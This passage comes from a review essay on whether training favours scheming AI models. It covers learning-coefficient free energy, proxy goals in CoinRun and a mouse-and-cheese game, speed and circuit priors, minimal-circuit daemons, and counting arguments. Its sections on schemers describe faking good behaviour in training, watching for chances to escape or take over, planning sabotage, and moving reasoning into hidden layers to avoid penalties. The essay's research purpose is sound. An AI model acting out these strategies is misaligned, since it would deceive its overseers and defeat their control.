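where L is now the loss of the best solution in the region. The second term reflects volume. With n examples, only settings with a loss within about 1/n of the best keep most of their weight. They have a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ ln n.

Suppose a proxy solution has L = 0.101 and λ = 20, and the intended solution has L = 0.100 and λ = 60. The intended solution fits slightly better, but the proxy is simpler.

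| Examples (n) | F of the proxy | F of the intended solution | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,194 | 1,553 | proxy |
| 100,000 | 10,330 | 10,691 | proxy |
| 527,000 | 53,490 | 53,490 | neither |
| 1,000,000 | 101,276 | 100,829 | intended |

The intended solution overtakes the proxy when 0.001n exceeds 40 ln n, or in other words when n/ln n exceeds 40,000. This happens near n = 527,000. The change is abrupt because F is on a logarithmic scale. Only 5,000 examples later, the odds are already about 100 to 1 for the intended solution. (The formula omits smaller terms, including the effect of the initial probabilities, which could shift the crossing point.)

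If both solutions have a loss of 0.100, the nL terms cancel and the solution with the lower λ is favoured at every n for which the formula holds. The proxy's free energy is lower by 40 ln n, so the odds in its favour are n^40 to 1, and more data of the same kind strengthen the preference for it. In the original CoinRun, no number of extra levels would favour "get the coin" if "go right" had the lower λ. If "get the coin" had the lower λ, extra levels would strengthen the preference for the intended goal instead.

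Watanabe also proved that the expected error of Bayesian predictions on new examples is about λ/n, so simpler solutions generalise better in this setting. But this result applies only when the new examples come from the same source as the training data, and a proxy does well on those too.

A region can have a small volume at one cutoff and still have a low λ, because λ describes only how the region narrows towards the bottom. This may matter for *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises much later, as in the longer modular arithmetic runs. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a competition between basins with different λ, whereas Fan and colleagues saw the measured volume fall. Measurements of volume and λ disagree elsewhere too. When Scherlis and Belrose made their cutoff stricter, local volume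 shrank about as fast as in an ordinary bowl, for which λ is d/2, but published estimates of λ for neural networks are well below that. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference arises because they compared behaviour instead of loss, or because they weighted volume by the starting distribution.

### The argument that aligned solutions may lose

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the free energy formula to alignment. Developers mostly try to align models by choosing training data, such as examples of good answers or human preferences between answers. Even if aligned behaviour is the best solution for those data, a simpler solution that fits slightly worse can have higher posterior probability until there are enough data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect aligned solutions to be complex, because human values involve many exceptions and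 edge cases. A shortcut that complies on most training inputs could be much simpler. They conclude that tests of behaviour aren't enough, and that alignment requires understanding how patterns in the data produce structures inside the model.

They consider the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that it also worked for early steam engines, until higher pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents and engineers needed thermodynamics. Another objection is that the necessary understanding may be impossible to achieve, in which case work on safeguards and policy would be more useful. They grant that this is quite plausible, but think progress in reading networks' internals justifies trying to achieve it.

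The argument depends heavily on aligned solutions having a higher λ, a claim supported by reasons but no measurements. An intended goal that a model can represent briefly, perhaps by pointing to its knowledge of what people want, might have a lower λ than a collection of shortcuts. Under the formula, the extra loss that a lower λ can offset also shrinks as data grow. With a trillion independent examples, a λ lower by a million offsets only about 0.00003 of extra loss. The case in which both solutions fit equally well is more worrying, because more data of the same kind cannot fix it.

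### A mouse that learns in stages

Reinforcement learning needs a different version of the theorem, because the agent's actions affect the data it sees. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) derives one by replacing the loss with *regret*, which is how far an agent's average return falls short of the best possible. The proof assumes that no episode can earn more than the optimal return from its starting position, which is true, for example, in environments without chance events.

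They then trained agents in a simplified version of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mouse-and-cheese game. The mouse moves on an open 11 by 11 grid and earns more for reaching the cheese sooner. In the main experiment, the cheese was in a random position in 60% of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest.

Training typically went through three phases, with long plateaus and quick transitions. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it took a shortest path to the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 training runs, the average estimate of λ was 28.4 in the first phase, 126.2 in the second and 328.7 in the third. Regret fell and λ rose sharply at each transition, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

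If training had stopped in the second phase, the result would have been an agent that heads for the corner. According to the extended theorem, the posterior favours such an agent over the optimal one when

δλ > (n/ln n) × δG

where δλ is how much lower its λ is and δG is how much higher its regret is. This is the inequality from the worked example, with regret in place of loss. If the cheese is always in the corner, δG is zero and any advantage in λ is enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem left open why training would settle on a proxy, and a lower λ is one possible reason.

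The staircases are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. An agent that uses the cheese's position needs more machinery than one that ignores it, so λ would probably rise with skill under almost any theory of learning. SGD might also pass through simple policies first because they are quicker to learn, rather than because anything like a posterior favours them. Late in the third phase, the estimates of λ gradually fell although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. This smaller effect bears more directly on the choice between equally good solutions, and Elliott and colleagues interpret it as SGD moving towards simpler versions of the same policy. But it occurred in a single small game, and among versions of one policy rather than between rival goals.

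### Does SGD follow the theorem?

The largest gap in all these arguments is that Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learning, but developers train models with SGD. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) use λ to choose training data that steer a network towards one algorithm over another, but they treat the correspondence between Bayesian learning and SGD as a hypothesis. There is some evidence for it, including the partial match that Mingard and colleagues found between SGD and random sampling. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite work in which small transformers first approached a general solution with a low λ and later moved to a memorised one with a higher λ, which is how the posterior would shift as n grows.

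In a problem called "Opposing staircases", Levine asks mathematicians to close the gap in a much simpler case, that of networks that only multiply matrices together. When such a network starts from suitable small weights, its training can be solved exactly. It learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first, so the loss falls in steps separated by plateaus. These plateaus lie near *saddles*, points where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. The usual definition of λ does not apply there because it requires a local minimum. The task is to find the right replacement and to prove or refute that it rises as the loss falls.

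Another of Levine's problems uses a one-dimensional version of CoinRun. A two-layer network learns to imitate good play, and the coin is placed at random in a fraction ε of episodes. The problem is to calculate how likely the trained network is to follow the rule "move right" when the coin is away from its usual position. For linear policies, the answer depends on how the input encodes the game, not on the random starting parameters. For networks of finite width, the problem is unsolved for every ε, even with two hidden units.

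Larsson (2026) partly links λ to gradient-based training in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. He studies gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, started at a setting where the loss is already zero. The noise makes the parameters wander among zero-loss settings. In one of his examples, with suitable exponents, the loss is a⁴b². It is zero along both axes, so they differ only in degeneracy, with λ equal to ½ on the axis where b = 0 and ¼ on the axis where a = 0. If the parameters start on the axis with the higher λ, his calculation for very small learning rates suggests that they drift to the crossing point, move onto the other axis and stay there.

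Larsson derives this limiting behaviour but doesn't prove that the process converges to it. His method doesn't cover the uneven noise of ordinary SGD, and it requires a smoother loss than ReLU networks have. Even if the result extends to real training, the parameters would reach only the most degenerate region connected to their starting point by a path of zero loss, even when a more degenerate solution exists elsewhere.

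## Does the cost of computation work against hidden goals?

Description complexity and the learning coefficient measure, in different ways, how simple a solution is, but not how much computation it takes to get from an input to an answer. That computation may count against schemers. A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its own goal, while a model that wants what its developers want can skip that step. If training favours solutions that reach the same answer with less computation, it should favour the model that skips it.

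### What a schemer has to work out

In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith attributes this *speed cost* to three kinds of reasoning. A schemer has to reason from a goal that lies beyond the current training episode to the conclusion that it should do well in training. It also has to check, often and accurately enough, whether it has a chance to escape or take over, even though its developers may set traps. If it works against its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding security holes in code, it also has to plan the sabotage and avoid getting caught.

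The people most worried about schemers tend to think all of this is easy for a capable model. Carlsmith finds this plausible for the decision to behave well, because the model only has to notice that avoiding modification now and gaining power later will serve its goals better. He is more doubtful about the rest, at least for models only somewhat more capable than humans. He compares looking for a chance to escape to planning a theft in a surveillance state where the police keep setting traps and control much of what people read. A schemer that waits too long gives humans time to improve their defences, perhaps with its help. If it spends too much thought on escaping, it does worse at its task and training penalises it.

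Sabotage is harder still, because a saboteur in the Manhattan Project, unlike a spy, could not pass for a loyal employee just by doing what loyal employees did. A schemer can avoid this extra work by doing nothing harmful until a clear opportunity comes, but it is also less dangerous until then. How much effort any of this takes depends on how capable the schemer is compared with whoever is watching it, just as an adult barely has to concentrate when playing a bluffing game against children.

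### Is a tenth of a per cent a lot?

Scheming takes extra computation, and even a small amount could decide which goals training selects if nothing outweighs it. The main thing that might outweigh it is that a schemer can have a simpler goal than an aligned model, since almost any goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well. Carlsmith roughly estimates both effects. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to behave well takes at least 10 steps, and the model can't start its task until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. A simpler goal reduces the number of parameters needed only slightly, because a capable model already has concepts such as honesty. He estimates that pointing to one of them as a goal takes at most 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model. As a percentage,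 the extra computation is about 1,000 times larger than the reduction in parameters, so he guesses that it matters more.

This comparison treats a given percentage of computation as worth roughly the same percentage of parameters. The usual definition of a speed prior gives a very different exchange rate. A simplicity prior makes the probability of a program proportional to 2^(−l), where l is its length in bits. The *speed prior* also divides by t, the number of steps the program takes to run:

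P(program) ∝ 2^(−l) / t

Doubling a program's running time therefore lowers its probability as much as adding one bit to its length, as *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018) points out. A schemer that takes 0.1% longer is only 0.1% less likely, while a program one bit shorter is twice as likely. The schemer would be more likely than the aligned model if its simpler goal saved a hundredth of a bit, and a million parameters hold far more than that. So the same two estimates favour the aligned model at Carlsmith's exchange rate and the schemer at this one. Neither rate comes from measurements of neural networks.

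Carlsmith calls his calculation "very initial and hazy" and suspects that both effects could be too small to distinguish from noise. A developer who stops training a little earlier, or gives the model a little more room to reason, may cause a change larger than 0.1%. Training would have to optimise very hard to be sensitive to such small differences.

An anonymous post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), examines the tradeoff between speed and simplicity by comparing three idealised programs. An honest program stores a good proxy for the intended goal and pursues it. A simple deceptive program stores only the simplest possible goal, so in every episode it has to work out again that it needs to perform well and what that involves. A fast deceptive program stores both goals and runs a quick test to see which to pursue. For example, it could look for the factors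 of a published number too large for anyone to factor yet, and behave well until it finds them.

The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so it loses under any mixture of the two priors. The simple deceptive program is shorter than the honest one but slower, so the result depends on whether the penalty is smaller for storing a fact or for working it out again each time. The post argues that the penalty for storing is usually smaller, because working something out means going through many candidates that turn out to be wrong, though it describes this as a vague intuition.

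All three programs use the same general planning procedure with different goals, but one reader objected that training may not produce a planner separate from its goals. If the two aren't separate, schemers could face another disadvantage. Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he will get paid at the end. Carlsmith would bet on the first to be the better bricklayer, since that man's tastes and habits all concern bricks. A model with many small preferences about its task might similarly outperform one that has to derive everything from a distant goal. Carlsmith finds the idea speculative and gives it little weight.

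### Time, size and depth

A prior can penalize computation in several ways, and the choice affects how likely a schemer is. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) uses "speed prior" for a family of priors. Some apply to programs and combine length with running time, which can be either the average over typical inputs or the maximum over all inputs. Others apply to *circuits*, which consist of simple gates (such as AND, OR and NOT) joined by wires that never form a loop. A *circuit-size prior* favours circuits with fewer gates. A *circuit-depth prior* favours circuits in which the longest chain of gates from input to output is short.

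For example, checking whether at least one of eight inputs is 1 takes seven two-input OR gates. The circuit has a depth of seven if the gates form a single chain, but a depth of three if they are arranged in layers of four, two and one. Both circuits have the same size, so only a depth prior distinguishes them.

A schemer's extra reasoning always adds gates, so a circuit-size prior always penalizes it. A circuit-depth prior penalizes it only if the rest of the circuit has to wait for the result. Running time depends on the steps a program executes, so a program can contain elaborate plans for a takeover that add nothing to its running time as long as it doesn't use them.

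For the same reason, a prior that penalises only computation time favours a lookup table. Looking up an answer is faster than computing it, and the program spends time only on the entry it reads. The table below gives rough figures for a list of a million yes-or-no answers with no pattern in them.

| What the prior charges for | Cost of the lookup table |
|---|---|
| Running time only | about 20 steps, since 20 yes-or-no choices single out one entry in a million |
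| Length and running time (the speed prior) | about a million bits of length, plus the equivalent of 4 bits for time |
| Circuit size | up to about a million gates |
| Circuit depth | a few dozen gates in a row |

A lookup table does not scheme, but it is useless for any input that was not in training. Milder speed priors have a milder form of this problem. *Training trace priors and speed priors* (2022) notes that these priors favour circuits that store the results of slow calculations for all the cases in the training data. Hubinger gives the example of a model that learns to predict how spheres bounce in a box. If the spheres in training only ever hit their near neighbours, the simplest rule covers collisions between any two spheres, but it is faster to check only the neighbours. The faster model fails once the spheres mix.

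A useful speed prior therefore has to favour simplicity too, which again raises the question of how much simplicity to give up for a given reduction in computation time. Using circuit size avoids having to choose this rate, because the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. Hubinger sees no particular reason why the resulting balance would rule out schemers, but no strong reason why it wouldn't. He leans towards thinking that a stronger bias towards speed would make models safer, though perhaps they would perform less well.

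### A network that always does the same amount of work

SGD adjusts the parameters of one network rather than searching over programs or circuits of different sizes, and an ordinary network sends every input through the same layers. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* acknowledges that developers set the number of layers and that SGD can't reduce it. If training removes the computation a network uses to decide whether to behave well, the network still takes just as long to produce its answer.

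The deliberation therefore reduces the model's performance only if it takes up capacity that the model could have used for its task. In Carlsmith's example, the ten steps don't reduce performance if the task needs only 9,000 of the 10,000 available steps, or if other parts of the network can work on the task at the same time, which he grants is possible.

If the deliberation does hurt performance, the schemer earns less reward. Carlsmith separates this effect from an inductive bias toward speed, which SGD might have even when reward is equal. The distinction matters because arguments for worrying about schemers often start from models with perfect training records, as Hubinger's does. A schemer with a perfect record can't have lost any reward to its extra reasoning. That reasoning could still lower its reward on difficult tasks, where spending more computation on the task keeps improving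 the result.

It is less clear why SGD would prefer faster solutions among those with equal reward. One possible reason is that a computation that uses fewer units is more degenerate, and so may occupy a larger volume of parameter space. But this would be a preference for simplicity, and it would apply equally to extra reasoning that took no extra time. Carlsmith similarly says that the extra reasoning may need its own machinery in the network's weights. If it does, scheming adds complexity as well as computing time, and it is misleading to say that a simplicity bias favours schemers while a speed bias works against them.

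### When models reason in text

A model that reasons in text before it answers uses more computation the longer it reasons, because each additional word requires at least one more pass through the network. Developers can discourage long reasoning by subtracting a little from the reward for every word. A schemer that writes out its reasons for behaving well then loses reward for those words, even if it has spare capacity.

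Such a penalty could detect quite small differences. Suppose the reasoning for a task averages 2,000 words, with a standard deviation of 500, and the schemer's reasons take up 20 of them. In any one attempt, 20 words are too few to distinguish from the normal variation in length. Over 5,000 attempts with those words and 5,000 without, the expected difference in average length is twice its standard error. A long training run can include many more attempts than that.

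But the penalty applies to the words and not to the goal, so a schemer might avoid it by doing the same reasoning inside the network's layers, where nobody can read it. It might also do the reasoning once and remember the result. Text already works as a memory within a task, so a model that decides in its first sentence to behave well doesn't have to decide again in its second. Hubinger counts memory among the main weaknesses of the speed argument, because remembering what the developers want takes much less time than working it out again. If the memory lasts from one episode to the next, the computation this reasoning adds to each episode can become negligible.

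Carlsmith adds two complications. A remembered conclusion takes up space, much as a goal does, so the schemer may lose some of its supposed advantage in simplicity. And once the conclusion "do well in training" is producing good behaviour, SGD might keep it and discard the goal it came from. The model would then want to do well in training for its own sake, and would no longer be a schemer. Looking for chances to defect is harder to replace with a remembered answer, because the right answer may change with every new situation.

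### Would the smallest circuit skip the question?

A mild bias against computation might not be enough to rule out schemers, but an extreme one could in principle. In *Open question*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) considered the extreme case, asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can ever be a *daemon*. By this he means an agent that has its own goal and makes good predictions only because they happen to serve that goal.

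He suspects that it can't. If a daemon uses complex reasoning to answer the question "Should I predict well?", a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and answer "yes" directly. It would solve the problem equally well and could never answer "no".

Proving this is difficult, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. The parts of a circuit can also be so entangled, as if by encryption, that no efficient procedure could start from the daemon and produce the smaller circuit. The smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to show this without an efficient method for building it. Christiano did not think the answer would matter much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods have a strong bias towards simplicity. He hoped that looking for the answer would produce concepts useful for more important problems.

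His intuition applies only to agents that behave well as a means to something else. A circuit that pursues a proxy for its own sake doesn't compute whether it should predict well, so there is no such step to remove. Proxies can also save computation. In the original CoinRun, an agent that just runs to the right doesn't need to find the coin, so a bias towards speed could favour the wrong goal over the intended one.

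### The fastest search and the fastest model

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues that even the smallest circuit can be deceptive, because it might contain its own learning process. He calls a circuit deceptive if it behaves harmfully in at least one situation, which is a broader category than scheming.

1. Assume there is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit that performs well enough on average first searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it. The tasks might all have the form "here are some labelled images; now label this new one".
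2. Assume that for at least one task in the set, this search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task. Each episode begins in one of the original tasks, chosen at random, and stays there until the end. The average reward in the large task is then the same as the average over the set.
4. A circuit therefore performs well enough on the large task exactly when it performs well enough on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. In episodes drawn from the task in step 2, it runs a deceptive policy. The smallest circuit for the large task is therefore deceptive.

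Christiano's shortcut doesn't help here because the deceptive reasoning is in a policy that the circuit finds while running, not in the circuit's fixed design. The smallest circuit for the job must find an adequate policy with little computation, and the policy that takes the least computation to find isn't necessarily the one that takes the least to run.

Suppose a circuit searches blindly for a policy, trying shorter descriptions first, and that a slow policy takes 20 bits to describe while a fast one takes 60. There are about a million 20-bit descriptions and about 10^18 60-bit ones. Even if the fast policy runs a thousand times faster, finding it takes far more computation than it saves. A search that tries to save computation is therefore likely to return a simple policy. If simple policies for complex tasks tend to be deceptive, penalizing computation would not prevent deception.

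Hubinger concludes that penalising computation can't be a complete solution, though it might be part of one. Finding a penalty that a learned search would also apply to the policies it looks for remains an open problem. He later acknowledged in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that simplicity priors may have a similar problem, since the simplest search procedure doesn't necessarily use the same measure of simplicity.

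### How much the argument proves

Readers of the 2019 post pointed out that the proof doesn't use any property of deception. Replacing "deceptive" with "prints the number 7" would give an equally valid proof that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks prints a 7 in one of them, so does the smallest circuit for the combined task. Steps 3 and 4 only turn a claim about several tasks into a claim about one task, and they don't require the circuit to contain a search.

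All the substance is therefore in the assumptions. Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general, and replied that the details about search are there to make the assumptions plausible. Step 2 still depends on the separate claim that a search which favours simple policies will sometimes find deceptive ones, and without that claim the argument does not support its conclusion.

Step 1 is also open to doubt. People use machine learning because they don't know how to write a good image classifier directly, but a directly written one would run faster. One critic of the post argued that if the smallest circuit leaves out unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should also leave out unnecessary searching and instead contain the policies that a search would have found.

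Hubinger answers that storing a separate solution for each task takes too many gates as the number of tasks grows. If a learning procedure takes ten million gates and each stored solution takes 1,000, learning takes fewer gates once there are more than 10,000 tasks. He gives the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to imagine a lookup table that beats a step-by-step search. The critic accepts that a pure lookup table would lose on a large enough set of tasks, but still expects a collection of good shortcuts to beat a general search. The dispute depends on whether such shortcuts exist for the tasks that developers care about and how many gates they need, and the proof assumes an answer to both questions.

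A simpler way for a minimal circuit to contain an agent is for its task to require one. One of Christiano's examples is a circuit that predicts what he will do. A sufficiently accurate one may have to reproduce much of his planning, including any plans to behave differently later. Similarly, suppose an opponent plays one way in practice games and another way in games that matter. A circuit that predicts the practice games by modelling how the opponent thinks may also contain the opponent's hidden intentions. These cases show that "no minimal circuit contains a daemon" is false as a general statement, but not whether the search for small circuits ever adds an agent that the task didn't require. A theorem about that would first need a definition of which tasks don't already have an agent built into them.

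## Do simplicity and counting arguments show that training favours schemers?

Scheming takes extra computation, which counts against schemers, but two well-known arguments suggest that training favours them. One is that there are more ways to be a schemer than to be an honest model that performs equally well. The other is that a schemer can have a simpler goal. Both arguments compare finished models and ignore how training reached them.

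### Counting the goals that would pass training

Carlsmith sets out the counting argument in steps. Suppose developers reward a model for each gold coin it collects during a training episode.

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It can want gold coins in the episode, or something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can want almost anything, as long as its goal extends beyond the episode.
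3. In this sense, more of the possible models that do well in training are schemers than are not.
4. Other things equal, SGD will therefore probably select a schemer.

The argument assumes that scheming works, for instance that good behaviour can stop training from changing a model's goal. The word "more" is also imprecise, because there are infinitely many possible goals. Comparing sets of them requires a *measure*, which gives each set a weight. Carlsmith notes that parameter settings can be counted literally, because a real computer can store only finitely many of them.

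Counting alone can lead to absurd conclusions, such as that factories can't reliably build cars because almost no arrangement of car parts is a car. The counting argument for schemers partly avoids this problem by counting only models that do well in training, but it still requires SGD to be about equally likely to pick any of them. Carlsmith calls this the *strict counting argument* and doubts it. SGD may favour a less common kind of model, just as someone in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one may still choose a Mexican restaurant because they prefer the food.

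He also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large number of schemer-like goals. Suppose there are 2^100 (about 10^30) of them for every other goal that fits the training data. If each step of gradient descent can halve the options, 100 steps are enough to cancel out that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps. However, if a schemer gets exactly as much reward as an honest model, gradient descent can only cancel out the ratio with the help of an inductive bias against schemers.

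Carlsmith is persuaded instead by a vaguer argument, which he calls the *hazy counting argument*. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a good reason to think that training avoids schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals still matters. A model could also behave well because it wants the staff who built it to get pay rises, but he sees no need to give that possibility the same weight, because it is one odd goal among many. He admits that the argument is unprincipled, and wonders whether it persuades him partly because the people he reads already take schemers seriously.

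Overall, Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat more capable than humans and was trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. The estimate assumes that the model has coherent goals and understands its own situation.

### A short goal and a long chain of inference

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger gives a more specific argument for the case in which training finds much the same simple solution by any route. He imagines a model as having a world model, a planning procedure, and an objective. Any model that does well on hard enough tasks needs roughly the same world model and planning procedure, so these models differ in complexity only because of their objectives.

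An internally aligned model must store everything its developers want. A corrigibly aligned model stores a pointer to what they want, which can also be complicated, because "what Bob, the head of the company, says" and "what the person in that chair says" sometimes refer to different things. A schemer stores any long-term goal, such as "paperclips", and works out the rest as it runs. A more complicated training objective makes the aligned models more complicated too, but the schemer's goal stays the same length, so Hubinger concludes that training must eventually favour schemers.

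He doesn't know by how much. If each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, a 10-bit gap makes the schemer 1,024 times as likely as the aligned model. He suggests that something as simple as combining several models might overcome that. A 10,000-bit gap makes the odds about 10^3010 to 1, and developers might have to redesign training altogether.

Hubinger presents the simplicity argument as a refinement of the counting argument, and the two can amount to the same thing. Suppose a network has 100 bits to store its goal, and any bits it doesn't need can take any value. A goal that takes 10 bits leaves 90 free, so 2^90 settings produce it, compared with 2^70 for a goal that takes 30 bits. So even if every setting is equally likely, the simpler goal is 2^20 (about a million) times as likely.

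The size of the gap depends on what developers train for. Carlsmith points out that the training objective might be as simple as "get gold coins in this episode". Hubinger himself, with colleagues, has suggested that the goal of minimising errors in predicting the next piece of text is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. That is part of why he worries less about schemers in *pretraining*, the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text.

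### How much simpler is a schemer's goal?

Carlsmith derives the ceiling of 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model by estimating how many parameters it takes to store a complicated idea such as honesty. If the model stores at least 10,000 such ideas in at most 1% of its parameters, each idea takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer whose goal takes a single parameter therefore saves at most 999,999 parameters.

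But a schemer also needs a concept of honesty, because it has to understand honesty to fake it. An aligned model only needs something extra to make that concept its goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but once someone knows both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing one takes more machinery than pursuing the other.

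The schemer keeps an advantage if some concepts are easier to point to than others. For example, a model might store its concepts in a numbered list and point to each one by its number. If the intended goal is number 12,634, the pointer takes 14 bits. A schemer can use any suitable goal among the first 100, which takes at most 7 bits. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best way to run a simplicity argument, although he doubts that networks contain anything like such a list. But even with 2^50 concepts, a pointer needs at most 50 bits, which at one parameter per bit is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

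He considers these savings very small. Whether they are depends, as with speed, on whether simplicity matters only through reward. If it does, a simple goal helps by leaving more parameters free for the task, and the saving matters only as a share of the network. But if SGD also favours simple models when reward is equal, and each extra bit halves a model's probability, the same savings produce enormous odds:

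| What the schemer saves | Share of a trillion parameters | Odds if each bit halves the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bits (the numbered list) | 7 in a trillion | 128 to 1 |
| 50 bits (the longest pointer) | 1 in 20 billion | about 10^15 to 1 |
| 999,999 bits (a whole concept) | 1 in a million | about 10^301,030 to 1 |

Nobody has shown that the odds in the last column apply to goals. The bound on P(f) for random networks has a similar form but applies to whole tables of outputs, not to goals.

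If training selects this hard for simple goals, it should produce some schemers whose goals are unrelated to their training. For example, if "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to get gold coins should end up with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and most accounts of scheming assume goals closer to the training task, such as getting gold for all time. Ideas that matter in training might be easier to turn into goals. But the intended goal and the reward matter a great deal in training, so the same advantage should apply to them.

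Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken the motive for scheming. If SGD keeps replacing a schemer's goal with simpler ones however well the model behaves, good behaviour doesn't protect the goal. Carlsmith also notes that one common explanation of simplicity bias doesn't apply well to goals. A preference for simple patterns helps a network predict the world because real patterns tend to be simple. Unless there are moral facts to discover, there is no true goal for a simple guess to match.

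### Would networks always memorise?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer with a parallel argument. A network that generalises has to give fairly specific answers on new inputs, while a network that memorises its training data can give any answers on them. More functions memorise than generalise, so by the same reasoning SGD should select a network that memorises. Many people expected this before deep learning took off, but it turned out to be false.

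One of their examples is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. The training set had 992 problems, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions get all of them right. A function picked uniformly at random from these would solve about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems, yet the trained network generalised. The parallel argument also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, since they can compute more functions, but they usually generalise better. Bad solutions are also within reach. Using the same kind of poisoning as Scherlis and Belrose, Tom Goldstein and colleagues found bad solutions close to the path that SGD took. These did little better than chance on new data, while SGD's own solution got 98.5% right.

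Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. But the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

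- If the two end points are random, the probability is 1/3.
- If the chord crosses a random radius at right angles, at a random point along it, the probability is 1/2.
- If the chord's midpoint is a random point inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats something different as equally likely, and we can tell which is right only if we know how the chord is drawn. Counting goals, counting functions and counting parameter settings can likewise give different answers.

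### Counting with weights

The argument about memorising gives every function equal weight, whereas a real network's prior mostly favours simple ones. Hubinger replied that a counting argument has to count algorithms or parameter settings, and that this count favours generalising. A short program for addition leaves most of a network's memory free, while a long table of memorised answers fills much of it. As with the 100-bit goals, more parameter settings therefore implement the short program.

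This reply answers the objection to the counting method but leaves open whether a count would favour schemers. Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to carry out the count.

One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay asked what counting contributes once some models are much more probable than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, its bias is almost certainly close to 0.6, although most possible biases are somewhere else. The reader also cited CoinRun, where agents trained with the coin moved in 2% of levels learned to go for it much more often, even though astronomically many strange goals fit that training set. Another reader answered that those agents were far from capable of scheming, and that nearly any long-term goal fits the training data of a model that is capable of it.

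The claim that many goals lead to scheming still holds after this exchange, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve those goals. The claim that few goals lead to honest good behaviour is weaker than it seemed, because a pointer to a concept the model already has may be enough to produce such behaviour. But we can't infer what SGD selects from the number of goals alone, because that number has to be multiplied by the average probability of SGD selecting each one, which nobody knows. In Carlsmith's hypothetical case, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for each alternative. If the average schemer-like goal is 2^120 times less probable than the alternative, the alternative is still about a million times more probable than all the schemer-like goals combined.

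### How much can ignorance justify?

The hazy version of the counting argument is harder to refute because it is a weaker claim. Belrose and Pope object that it still relies on the principle of indifference, applied to "ways" of becoming a schemer that nobody has defined. The same reasoning would have supported serious worry about networks memorising their training data.

Carlsmith replied that such a worry would have been reasonable before the evidence came in. Suppose Bob's town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Last week Bob went golfing, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. That is evidence about his taste in leisure, but it is very weak evidence about where he eats. Similarly, the fact that networks generalise makes scheming less likely only if they generalise because of a property that schemers lack. If that property is simplicity,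 the question is again whether schemers are simple.

Belrose and Pope briefly suggest two properties of this kind. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make it hard to implement the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to need. Networks are also biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically on a subtle sign that it could escape. Both points also apply to models that don't scheme, since any capable agent needs long chains of reasoning, and a single "not" in an instruction should reverse what an honest model does.

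They conclude that the probability that schemers emerge spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's 25% is not quite comparable, because he assumes a model that already has coherent goals and understands its situation. Some of the gap may therefore come from doubts about whether training produces such models.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a middle position, that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works. In the comments on the post, its author considers all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of them would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs repeatedly. A critic replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of possible AI systems, unless someone built the desired answer into the space. As the author points out, that is also a counting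 argument about spaces, and it has the same weakness.

### Is a goal a separate part of the network?

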